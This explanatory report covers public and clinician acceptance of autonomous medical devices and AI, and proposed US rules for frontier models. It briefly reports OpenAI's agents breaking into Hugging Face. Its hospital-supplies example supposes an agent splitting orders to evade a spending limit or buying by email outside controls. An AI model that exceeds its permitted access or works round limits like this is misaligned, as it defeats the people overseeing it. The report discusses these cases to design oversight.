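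The researchers also tested two advertisements for a real skin cancer app, and Google displayed them 14,013 times. One said only that the algorithm checked moles for cancer, and about 3.3 per cent of viewers clicked on it. The other added that the algorithm compared the moles' shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles, and about 6.4 per cent clicked.

A click is a small commitment. The extra sentence made people feel they understood the software better, but it did little to improve their actual understanding and would not help anyone predict the app's result for a particular mole. A company could use the same technique to win trust for a bad product.

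### Newer results depend on the label

Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, randomly assigned 1,762 US adults to read different descriptions of a doctor. Trust and willingness to seek care were highest when the description said the doctor did not use AI, and lowest when it said the doctor used AI extensively. The doctor remained in charge in every version, so a human's presence did not remove the reluctance, although it had in Longoni's experiment.

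The preference can reverse when people do not know who wrote the advice. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes an experiment in which 300 people rated medical answers without knowing their source. They found the AI's answers more trustworthy and satisfying than the doctors', even when the AI was wrong.

Health professionals can prefer AI's writing too. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, reports mixed results that often favoured AI. In a 2023 study it covers, health professionals chose a chatbot's answer over a doctor's 78.6 per cent of the time.

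People risk less when they rate advice than when they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separated these situations, and reports a strong preference for human advice among people deciding whether to follow it. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people found nurses more credible than AI, but that the advice itself often affected their trust more than its source did.

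In January 2026 OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health and wellness questions. Many of them may still prefer a doctor, but a chatbot is free and available at once. Users also still decide what to do with the information, so this figure does not show that people would let an AI treat them unattended.

General surveys usually find support for medical AI with a doctor in charge. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*, a 2026 review of 35 Italian studies, found acceptance of 80 to 96 per cent among patients, on conditions that included oversight by a physician, and 68 to 98 per cent among health professionals. *Trusted autonomous systems in healthcare*, a 2021 review by Hesketh, found similar opinions in Britain and concluded that the public mainly wants AI not to replace the relationship between patient and clinician.

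### People who already wear a machine

Studies of people with implanted defibrillators usually measure anxiety and quality of life rather than trust. Mark and colleagues (2008) followed patients in the SCD-HeFT heart failure trial. At three months and at one year, those with defibrillators reported better psychological wellbeing than those on conventional treatment, but the difference had disappeared by 30 months. Patients who had received a shock in the previous month reported a worse quality of life.

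An implanted defibrillator can act without permission, but having one did not make the average patient more distressed, although its shocks did. This is only indirect evidence of trust. Dietvorst's participants abandoned the model after it made a mistake, but patients cannot easily do the same with a defibrillator, because a clinic has to reprogram it or a surgeon has to remove it.

Wearers of insulin systems can switch the automation off, so their behaviour is more revealing. Most participants in the MiniMed 670G trial kept the device, but it did less well in ordinary use. Messer and colleagues (2020) followed 92 young people who had started using the 670G, and about 30 per cent gave up its automated mode within six months. They complained mainly about calibrating the sensor, frequent alarms and the time needed to keep the system working.

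These young people objected to how much work the machine required of them, while participants in AI surveys usually worry that a machine will do too much alone. The two groups are hard to compare, because wearers have a serious illness, agreed to use a device and know it from experience, while most survey participants are imagining a product they have never used. Even patients who may depend on a defibrillator have wanted doctors to have the final say over AI.

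### What US prescribers would allow

Professionals are more cautious when asked about machines acting with no doctor involved. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs, three-quarters of them physicians, whether AI should be able to prescribe without a clinician's sign-off.

Support was 5 per cent or less for new prescriptions of any kind and for refills of high-risk drugs. For refills of low-risk drugs, it was 23.5 per cent when the patient's condition was uncomplicated and 14 per cent when it was complex. Doctronic's pilot in Utah covers some low-risk drugs, but also blood thinners, which many prescribers would probably consider high-risk.

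Of these clinicians, 86 per cent already used AI at work. But LaRocco and colleagues recruited them through email lists, and most came from one university hospital system. People with strong views may have been more likely to answer, and the researchers expect some negative bias. Even if the sample had been random, a sample of this size means the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 31 per cent, rather than exactly 23.5 per cent.

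The survey then described an AI that stops and passes a case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a set level. About two-thirds of respondents said they would not permit AI prescribing without this safeguard. They would not necessarily accept every AI that had it.

Such a safeguard works only if the AI's confidence is "calibrated", or matches how often it is right. Suppose an AI prescribes without a clinician's review whenever it reports at least 95 per cent confidence. If it is well calibrated, no more than about one in 20 of those prescriptions will be wrong. If it is poorly calibrated, one in five might be. Respondents rated a system with uncalibrated confidence as less safe than one that never passed cases to a clinician, perhaps because uncalibrated confidence offers false reassurance.

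Prescribers also wanted different information depending on why the AI was unsure:

| Reason for low confidence | Wanted a comparison of possible drugs | Wanted only the patient's data |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence does not favour one drug | 71.0% | 15.3% |
| The AI's training data included few similar patients | 36.9% | 46.9% |

In the first case, the AI can summarise a real medical disagreement. In the second, its suggestions may have little basis and could mislead the clinician.

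### Who prescribers would hold responsible

LaRocco and colleagues also described four cases in which a patient had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI had prescribed. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5. In all four cases, they assigned more responsibility on average to the three organisations than to the two individuals. Patients received the least, even though they had agreed to the use of AI.

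The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and a clinician had reviewed and approved its choice. Clinicians therefore seem willing to accept more responsibility when they have a real chance to decide. They also have an interest in placing blame elsewhere, and some wrote that they would refuse to use AI if they were liable for its mistakes. Another respondent objected to automatic refills, saying that approving requests helps clinicians notice when a patient is overdue for a check-up.

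LaRocco and colleagues argue that these conditions remove much of what people normally mean by autonomy. They say an AI that stops when unsure, sends cases to clinicians and shows its reasoning resembles "a heavily supervised decision-support tool".

An AI that passes uncertain cases to people would still act alone on the rest. FocalPoint, for example, left doubtful cervical smears to laboratory staff but filed others as normal without human review. Requiring an AI to pass on uncertain cases limits where it may act alone, but how much autonomy it keeps depends on the confidence threshold. Only 5.3 per cent of respondents wanted the AI company to set that threshold.

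### When doctors follow wrong advice

Patients and prescribers both want human review, but its value depends on whether reviewers catch mistakes. Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice that half of the doctors received on three of the cases.

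Doctors who received only correct advice scored about 85 per cent on average, and those who received some wrong advice scored about 73 per cent. The advice was wrong in only half of the second group's cases, so the drop in scores on those cases was probably about twice the overall gap. The trial was small and used written cases, but it showed that training did not prevent automation bias.

Experience makes radiologists less likely to be misled by a wrong suggestion from an AI, but even experienced ones are often misled. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 46 per cent.

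Doctors who say they distrust AI may still follow its advice. In another experiment, human experts provided all the advice about chest X-rays, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI lower in quality, yet wrong advice made participants' diagnoses less accurate whichever label it carried.

Clinicians could decide before seeing the AI's answer, as radiologists were supposed to do with early mammography software, but this would lose much of the time that AI might save. LaRocco and colleagues instead propose hiding the AI's recommendation when the patient is unlike those in its training data. That would protect clinicians from some poorly founded suggestions, but an overconfident model would still display its wrong answers.

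## Which features explain acceptance

Public attitudes alone cannot explain which machines act unattended. Patients usually want a doctor to have the final say, yet people with diabetes let a controller dose them while they sleep, and some British hospitals discharge patients after a skin cancer program finds nothing suspicious. Acceptance may also depend on the machine itself, including whether people can follow its rules, whether its task is narrow, and whether its makers have tested it well. It may depend on the setting too, such as whether anyone else could act in time and whether a profession would lose work. Each explanation fits several of the histories, so the cases that contradict it are the most useful.

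Acceptance also involves separate decisions by different people. A regulator permits a machine, a clinic or patient buys it, and users keep it switched on. Regulators approved Sedasys, a sedation machine, but almost no one bought it. The MiniMed 670G insulin system was approved and bought, but many of its young users stopped using the automated mode.

The table compares twelve machines. Many of its entries are matters of degree, and a reasonable critic could change several of them.

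| Machine | Rules people can follow | Narrow task | Main evidence | Quick feedback | Person could do the job in time | Takes over paid expert work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing | Yes | Yes | Design checks | Yes | Not in thick fog | No, pilots stay | Acts while pilots watch |
| Emergency Autoland | Yes | Yes | Design checks, test flights | Yes | No | No | Acts alone |
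| Pacemaker | Yes | Yes | Early patients | Yes | No | No | Acts alone |
| Implanted defibrillator | Yes | Yes | Recordings, then outcome trials | Yes | No | No | Acts alone |
| Infusion pump | Yes | Yes | Comparison with older pumps | No | Yes, with much labour | Routine nursing | Acts alone on orders |
| Sedasys | Yes | Yes | Randomised trial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approved, then abandoned |
| AutoPap (cervical smears) | Partly | Yes | Accuracy study | No | Yes | Some | Allowed to file some slides alone |
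| Heart-trace program | Yes | No | Accuracy studies | No | Yes | Yes | Advises |
| Insulin controller | Mostly | Yes | Randomised trials | Yes | Not during sleep | No | Acts alone |
| IDx-DR (eye disease) | No | Yes | Accuracy study in clinics | No | Yes, but specialists are scarce | Some | Diagnoses alone |
| ChestLink (chest X-rays) | No | Yes | Accuracy on past images | No | Yes | Some | Reports normal films alone |
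| Doctronic (prescriptions) | No | No | Agreement with doctors | No | Yes | Yes | Doctors still approved renewals in July 2026 |

The table has no column for responsibility because the maker, user and regulator of nearly every machine share it, and a yes or no would hide their disputes about who is responsible.

### Three ways to understand a machine

People who ask for a legible machine may want to know how it works inside, predict what it will do, or work out afterwards why it did something. A machine can meet one of these demands but not another. The neural network that imitated an existing insulin controller is hard to interpret, but engineers can learn how it behaves by running it on millions of simulated patients. MCAS, the software in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, followed a simple rule that investigators could reconstruct, but the Lion Air pilots could not predict what it would do because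 Boeing had not told them it existed.

Being able to understand how a machine works does not explain acceptance well. The FDA let IDx-DR diagnose without a doctor even though the clinic cannot see how it reaches a result. Programs that read heart traces followed written rules that any cardiologist could check, but they were never allowed to work unattended. The FDA had published how Sedasys responded to each oxygen reading, but hospitals did not buy it.

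Predictability fits the histories better. The machines that act alone generally run software that stays the same until the maker releases a new version, although some insulin systems adjust their settings to the wearer. Regulators could therefore test a program and expect the results to apply to the version patients would use. But heart-trace programs and Sedasys were predictable too, so predictability may have been necessary but not sufficient.

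### London's argument for accuracy

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should judge medical AI by its proven accuracy rather than by whether anyone can explain its answers. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) sets out his case before replying to it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and still do not know exactly why lithium steadies mood. Evidence that patients improved was enough reason to use both drugs.

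London added that good explanations can mislead. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much of the breast as possible, because a plausible theory implied that this would stop the disease from returning. Trials eventually proved the theory wrong.

London also warned that insisting on simple models can harm patients. If an opaque program finds 90 of every 100 cancers and an explainable one finds 85, a hospital that chooses the explainable one will miss five more. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of some benefit that makes up for such losses. He would still restrict each opaque program to tasks on which researchers have confirmed its accuracy, and test it against ordinary care before wide use. The FDA treated IDx-DR in much this way, with a narrow intended use and a trial in ordinary clinics.

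Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate program does not necessarily make patients healthier, because the outcome depends on what clinicians do with its advice. Doctors may ignore a program they find opaque, so a slightly less accurate one that they understand could help more people. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that designers usually do not have to choose between accuracy and intelligibility, because simple models often match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements, as much medical data do.

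The history of mammography software supports the point about clinicians' responses. But those responses matter much less for a machine that acts unattended, such as an insulin controller, because no clinician interprets its output before it takes effect.

Other critics attack the comparison with drugs. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus and no trend over time. They report the argument that drug trial results carry over to new hospitals better than AI trial results do. A program for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting.

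Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way year after year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even a locked program can become less accurate when the world changes. They imagine one that has learned to associate living near a toxic factory with severe cancer. If the factory closes, the program may keep overestimating the risk for people with that postcode.

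This objection is more serious for unattended machines, since nobody looks at each result and notices that something has changed. But there are remedies besides explaining each result. Staff at the Thai hospital didn't need to know how the program worked to see that it was rejecting images. Blackman and Veerapen argue that clinicians can compare their own patients with those in a program's training data, and that a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation.

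The best reply to London comes from the history of scurvy, retold in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024). In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind ran a trial in which lemons cured the disease. The remedy remained in dispute for more than a century, partly because it sometimes failed and nobody knew why. Lemon juice lost its effect after boiling or contact with copper, and limes worked less well than lemons. The discovery of vitamin C explained these failures.

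A trial can show that a treatment works under the trial's conditions, while an explanation helps people foresee where it will stop working. Boge and Mosig give a modern example. A program for detecting pneumonia on X-rays had learned to recognise images from an emergency department's machine, because more of the patients there had pneumonia. It would have looked accurate in that hospital but failed in another.

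The scurvy argument is a good reason for more research into how programs work, but not for requiring an explanation of every result at the bedside. If engineers discover that a program is recognising the scanner, they can fix the program before any clinic uses it.

*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) contrasts London's view with Boge and Mosig's and suggests looking for designs that provide both accuracy and explanation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) applies London's argument to the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. It contends that users mainly need to know in which kinds of case a model is likely to be wrong, which can be found by measuring its performance.

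Blackman and Veerapen generally doubt that explanations are essential, but they find the case against *autonomous* black boxes compelling. Regulators had already allowed such systems for eye disease and normal chest X-rays.

### What a narrow task makes possible

A defibrillator has so few possible actions that engineers can label its response to each recorded heart rhythm right or wrong and look for the kinds of rhythm it misclassifies. Nobody can draw up a similar list of right and wrong responses for a system that may answer any medical question.

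A bounded task also makes alarms easier to design, because designers can define what counts as trouble, such as glucose below 70 mg/dL or a camera image too dark to grade. They can also choose in advance what the machine should do when it cannot continue. An insulin pump that loses its sensor signal returns to its preset rates, and IDx-DR gives no diagnosis and leaves the patient for someone else to examine. These defaults are safe only if someone takes over in time, as the false alarms of the Tandem Mobi pump showed.

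A narrow task is the most consistent feature, since every machine in the table that acts alone has one. But it is not enough to secure acceptance. Sedasys was limited to one drug and two procedures and still was not accepted, and early mammography software only had to mark possible cancers but remained advisory.

It is much harder to tell whether a machine must have a narrow task to be accepted. Until recently almost every medical machine had a narrow task, so the histories include very few broad systems to judge by. The main older exception is programs that read heart traces, which choose among dozens of diagnoses. Doctronic's AI handles 192 drugs for patients who may have almost any medical history, and as of July 2026 doctors still had to approve its decisions in advance.

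### Three kinds of proof

Developers have used three main methods to verify unattended machines, and each can miss a fault that another would find.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss | Example of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised outcome trial | Whether patients do better with the machine | Rare failures and later design changes | Faulty defibrillator leads |
| Accuracy study | How often the result is right | Whether a right result improves anyone's health | Mammography software |
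| Design assurance | Whether engineers built what the requirements specified | Mistakes in the requirements | MCAS |

Véliz and colleagues give another reason for randomised trials. Suppose a program wrongly classes a harmless tumour as dangerous and a surgeon removes it. The patient recovers, and the program appears to have saved their life. Only a comparison with similar patients diagnosed without the program can show that it is causing needless operations.

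Strong clinical evidence has not predicted acceptance well. The FDA approved implanted defibrillators 11 years before the first major outcome trial, and infusion pumps spread with little clinical testing. The sedation machine Sedasys did well in a randomised trial but failed in the market. US radiologists adopted mammography software after Medicare raised payment for its use, and later studies found little benefit.

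Regulators seem to match the method to the task. Design assurance suits aircraft because failures must be too rare to count in testing. An accuracy study suits IDx-DR because its output is a classification that experts can check, and a specialist examines everyone it refers. Defibrillators needed outcome trials as well as accuracy in recognising rhythms, because only those trials could show that waiting longer before a shock was safer.

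The evidence regulators demand has also changed. Pacemakers entered use before US law required any federal review of new devices, so a comparison between pacemakers and AI partly reflects the difference between the regulatory standards of 1960 and those of 2020.

### When nobody else can act

A pacemaker must respond within about a second and an implanted defibrillator within several seconds. No doctor could approve each action in that time, so the alternative to letting the device act alone was usually no treatment. Garmin's emergency landing system is meant for an aircraft whose only pilot has collapsed, and insulin controllers provide much of their benefit while the wearer sleeps.

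Every machine in the table that did a job nobody else could do in time won acceptance. This may partly reflect survivorship bias, because a device that failed early would have left less of a history. Urgency also did not prevent resistance. Lown opposed the implanted defibrillator even though it was meant to treat people who would otherwise die within minutes.

The lack of a human alternative is not necessary for acceptance either, since laboratory staff could read the slides that AutoPap filed and radiologists could report the X-rays that ChestLink clears. A weaker version of this explanation is that people accept machines where experts are scarce or the work is tedious. This fits IDx-DR in American primary care and England's slowness to adopt similar software, since England already has trained people to grade the images. It also fits Virginia Mason, the Seattle hospital that adopted Sedasys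 because it had too few anaesthesiologists, though most other hospitals did not adopt it.

### Quick feedback and the insulin trials

A machine that can measure the effect of its last action can correct a mistake. When results are quick and measurable, researchers can also count errors within weeks instead of years.

The best evidence that feedback matters is a count of clinical trials. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) used language models to find and classify AI trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry. The registry listed 8,532 such trials by the end of April 2026. Only 184, about 2 per cent, tested systems that could change a treatment without a person reviewing each decision.

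Of those 184 trials, 125 concerned glucose control, though Rokach's discussion gives the number as about 130. Ten concerned anaesthesia and sedation. The rest included automated oxygen supply, ventilation, blood pressure drugs and nerve stimulation. Rokach attributes the pattern to signals such as glucose or blood oxygen, which a machine can follow continuously. Most other fields of medicine have no comparable signal.

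Rokach also mentions three decades of work on control theory and an established FDA route for insulin systems. Diabetes had all these advantages at once, so we can't use the count to separate their effects. The FDA route may even have contributed to the large number of trials, because companies and universities have more reason to test a product that regulators know how to approve.

The count has other weaknesses. It measures what researchers study, which may differ from what patients and hospitals accept. Language models assigned most of the categories from registry entries, and some of the paper's totals don't match. The search also used AI-related terms, so it probably left out most trials of pacemakers and defibrillators, the closed-loop machines with the longest record.

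Regulators accepted IDx-DR and ChestLink even though neither gets feedback and a clinic may not discover a missed case for a year or more. Diabetic eye disease usually progresses slowly enough for the next test to catch it, so the time available to find a mistake may matter more than how quickly the machine gets feedback. Sedasys, by contrast, monitored its patients continuously and adjusted the drug in response.

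### Responsibility and paid work

Regulators are more willing to authorise a machine when an organisation is clearly responsible for investigating faults, reporting injuries and issuing corrections. Tidepool took on that responsibility for an insulin algorithm that patients had written, and the FDA cleared the product.

The same algorithm is also the best counterexample, because hundreds of people chose to use it at home knowing that no company was responsible for it. Better nights apparently mattered more to them than being able to sue a company. Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for its eye program in its contracts, yet autonomous eye screening has spread slowly. Doctors use implanted defibrillators even though the manufacturers have strong legal protection from patients' lawsuits.

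Professional interest explains some of the resistance to Sedasys, which threatened anaesthesia fees. Doctors who insisted on reading every heart trace also had money to lose. Insulin controllers threatened nobody's fees, because patients had been doing the work unpaid.

But professions have not always opposed machines that could take their work. Anaesthesiologists helped to develop Sedasys, and an advisory panel backed AutoPap unanimously even though it would give laboratory staff fewer slides to read. Lown's objections to the defibrillator were mainly medical, and cardiologists stood to earn fees from looking after patients who had one.

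Acceptance may depend partly on how a machine affects specialists' work. AutoPap and ChestLink take the clearly normal cases and leave the difficult ones to experts. IDx-DR sends patients with suspected disease to eye specialists, so it can bring them business. Sedasys would have removed the anaesthesiologist from a profitable procedure.

Money and safety are hard to separate here because a machine can take work from a profession only if people in that profession can do it, in which case patients also have a human alternative. Every machine in the table that takes over paid work has such an alternative, so critics who cite lost fees and doctors who cite a safer option are citing the same cases.

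### Trust or reliance

Hatherley argues in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* that people can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it. In his example, a thief relies on a homeowner to leave her house at nine every Monday, but does not trust her, because she has no goodwill towards him and owes him nothing. A patient who trusts a doctor expects goodwill and can blame the doctor for a betrayal. AI has no motives and cannot bear blame, so Hatherley fears that patients will lose something valuable if doctors have to defer to it.

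Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, define trust more modestly, as relying on something with little monitoring or control. By this definition, people can trust a machine. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes three layers in their account. "Simple" trust is a willingness to rely on something without weighing the evidence, while "reflective" trust follows an assessment of how reliably it does the task. In "paradigmatic" trust, a person has made that assessment and no longer repeats it, like an insulin user who checks every dose for a month and then sleeps through the night without checking.

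Another account treats trust as handing over discretion. A clinic that uses IDx-DR lets the program decide which patients need a specialist because the people who built and sold it invited the clinic to do so. Those people, not the program, take on a duty to ensure that it works as promised, so trusting the program mostly means trusting them.

Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, compares criticising AI for being untrustworthy to criticising a vintage sports car for not loving its owner back. He thinks people mainly care whether the program is accurate and consistent.

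Mainz is probably right that patients can rely on a machine without trusting it. The recorded objections to pacemakers and defibrillators concerned batteries, false shocks and doubtful benefits, not a lack of goodwill. But patients cannot measure reliability for themselves, so they have to trust companies to report faults and regulators to act on the reports. Guidant, for example, kept selling old stock of defibrillators with an electrical fault for three years without telling doctors.

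### How little twelve cases can prove

Almost every machine that acts alone has a narrow task and stable software. Many also did something that people could not do in time or did not want to do, and several left doubtful cases to an expert. These features may well explain part of why societies accepted the machines, but we cannot tell from the histories how much each one contributed.

Seven explanations, each scored yes or no, allow 128 combinations, but there are only twelve machines. With so few cases, a meaningless feature can look important. Suppose we tossed a coin to decide whether each machine had each of seven invented features. Any one feature would have about a 4 per cent chance of matching the pattern of acceptance, or its opposite, in at least ten of the twelve cases. The chance that at least one of the seven would do so is 1 − 0.96⁷, or about one in four.

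The features of real machines do not vary independently. Older machines follow written rules largely because their designers had no practical alternative, and they also tend to have quick feedback and urgent tasks. Pacemakers therefore differ from AI in all three ways at once. The machines are also not independent of one another, since an approved device often makes approval easier for the next. The twelve machines are mostly well-known products, so the sample leaves out those that never reached a regulator.

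New cases could test some of these explanations. Rokach describes a registered trial in which a program that learns by trial and error doses the anaesthetic ciprofol during surgical abortion, while experienced anaesthesiologists treat the comparison group. Like Sedasys, the program works where feedback is quick and a capable human could do the job instead, but it has no written rules for the dose. Doctronic's AI lacks nearly every feature in the table that favours acceptance. If Utah lets it renew prescriptions without prior approval and patients keep using it, several of the explanations will look weaker.

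## What the device histories imply for oversight of general AI

Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs and does nothing else. The language models behind such products can attempt almost anything a person can do at a computer. Companies build them into agents, which use tools such as email and web browsers to carry out multi-step tasks. Some lawyers and legislators want to regulate this general AI roughly as the FDA regulates drugs and devices.

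In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), published five years before ChatGPT was released, the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by how predictable and how dangerous they are. He compared complex algorithms to drugs, because both can cause harm that is hard to predict or trace. Most algorithms would face light rules, such as disclosure or testing standards, while the most dangerous would need approval before sale.

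In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, traced much of the FDA's influence to its control over market entry. A company will pay for evidence if it cannot sell a drug without it. The FDA has less leverage once a product is on sale. Guidant's defibrillators fit this account, because after approving them the FDA depended on the company to report its own fault. This approach is hard to copy for general AI because a drugmaker has to show that a drug works against a stated disease, and nobody has settled what it would mean for a general model to "work".

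### Three bills before Congress

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, once openly supported licensing the most powerful models. The US government later turned against regulation, and state legislators also became more cautious after a fight over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills relied less on liability and more on requiring companies to publish their safety plans.

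In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Members of the House responded with a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). This power would be the counterpart of a device recall. It could work for a model that runs on its maker's computers, but not for one whose files thousands of people have downloaded.

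By December Congress had three broader bills on frontier models, the most capable general models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law.

| Bill | Control over release | Who tests | Nearest device counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Independent verification organisations | Premarket approval |
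| SAFE AI Act | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Government evaluators inside the companies | Product standards combined with factory inspection |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal standards, but the government can block dangerous models | Independent verification organisations | Europe's independent inspection bodies |

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the draft would also require incident reports and let the government stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

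Under the SAFE AI Act, the regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, according to Hashim and colleagues. Device law has no equivalent power. The FDA judges each defibrillator that Medtronic submits, but it does not control how quickly the company develops new ones.

The FRONTIER Act's use of private verifiers is controversial. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends it, arguing that adequate tests do not exist yet and that competing verifiers could develop them faster than a government office. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a different framework, points out that there are only about five leading developers, so government testers might be faster and more independent. The argument for government testers is stronger if companies can choose their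 own verifiers, because a strict verifier may then lose customers.

### Approval without published rules

The MONITOR Act would partly formalise what the US government already does. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how this began. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order on reviewing frontier models. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and the public lost access to them. Later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request.

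The administration finished its review framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, fears that a president could use secret standards to favour allies or punish critics. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office, makes a similar complaint. Both come from the president's political opponents, but the FDA has been more open. When it refused Sedasys, the maker knew the objections, appealed and eventually won approval, and anyone can read the agency's summary of the evidence. The think tank wants any restriction on a model to come with public disclosure and a right to go to court.

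### Slow review, capture and the missing intended use

Opponents of an approval regime worry first about delay. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in three months but took more than three years to reverse its refusal of Sedasys. An AI developer may replace a model in less time than that. People can also die because of delay. If the FDA had waited for a major outcome trial before approving implanted defibrillators, patients would have gone without them for another 11 years.

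Some of the delay depends on staffing. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each premarket application when it was approving 32 a year. Ten reviewers working 40-hour weeks could finish one in three weeks if they could divide the work evenly. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that approval before release is effective only if the agency has enough people and tools to keep up. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

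Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). This lobbying was not regulatory capture, because no regulator existed yet. But a costly review would favour established companies even if they did not help write its rules, because newcomers have less money to spend on evidence.

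Industry groups worry instead that regulators and auditors will learn too much. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a representative of NetChoice, a technology trade group, who said the FRONTIER Act's audits could endanger trade secrets. Device makers have taken a similar risk for decades by giving the FDA confidential designs, which it is not allowed to publish.

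General AI's lack of an intended use is harder to fix, because testers use a device's intended use to decide what to test. IDx-DR's testers could enrol adults with diabetes and count the cases of eye disease the device missed. An early version of the FRONTIER Act would have required developers to publish each model's intended uses, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A developer could satisfy that rule by listing writing, programming and analysis, which would give testers almost no guidance on what to test.

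Regulators could divide the job instead. One agency would check the underlying model for dangers that exist however it is used, such as skill at breaking into computers. The regulator of each field would authorise particular uses, such as renewing prescriptions. This would resemble the FDA's separate categories for insulin sensors, pumps and controllers, with the same risk of companies blaming each other for a failure.

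### An agent that reorders hospital supplies

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to keep it stocked with saline. The hospital uses 200 bags a day, deliveries take three days, and it wants another two days' supply in reserve, so its target is 1,000 bags. With 300 bags on the shelves and 400 on order, the agent should order 300 more. If it overlooked the bags on order, it would order 700, much as an insulin controller would overdose a patient if it ignored insulin that had not yet taken effect.

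A simple formula could do this arithmetic, but the hospital wants an agent that can also read a supplier's email about a shortage, find a substitute and negotiate a price. These tasks require judgment, and the agent can make mistakes in each of them.

The hospital might limit the agent to reordering 500 listed products from approved suppliers, spending up to $5,000 per order and $20,000 a day. The purchasing system should reject any order that breaks these limits, as the Therac-20's interlocks stopped the beam whatever its software did. Writing the limits into the agent's instructions would not be enough, because a language model may misread or fail to follow them. The daily limit matters because an agent that cannot place a $9,000 order may place two $4,500 orders instead. If the agent can also send email, it could agree a purchase outside the purchasing system, so the hospital would have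 to restrict its email too. Each restriction makes the agent safer, but also more like the formula the hospital could have used instead.

A hospital could give an AI purchasing agent permission in stages, with a clerk approving every order at first and later checking only a sample, as in Utah's prescribing pilots. By the 3/n rule, 600 orders without a serious mistake, or 12 days' worth at 50 orders a day, would suggest that such mistakes occur in fewer than one order in 200. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 orders without a serious mistake, or 600 days of checking. The hospital might reasonably let the agent order gloves without approval after two weeks but still require a clerk's approval for dialysis fluid. Even 600 days of orders may not include a national shortage, when the agent's judgment would matter most.

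**A safe default.** If the agent fails and stops, the 300 bags on the shelves will last a day and a half. The safer default is to switch to the formula and alert a clerk, as an insulin pump returns to its preset rates when it loses its sensor signal. Stopping halfway through a task can be worse than not starting. If an agent cancels an order and stops before securing a replacement, the hospital may have neither, so the system should require the replacement first. No single default will suit every task a general agent can attempt, so somebody has to choose one for each.

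**Incident reporting.** The FRONTIER Act's July text, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, listed four kinds of "critical safety incident":

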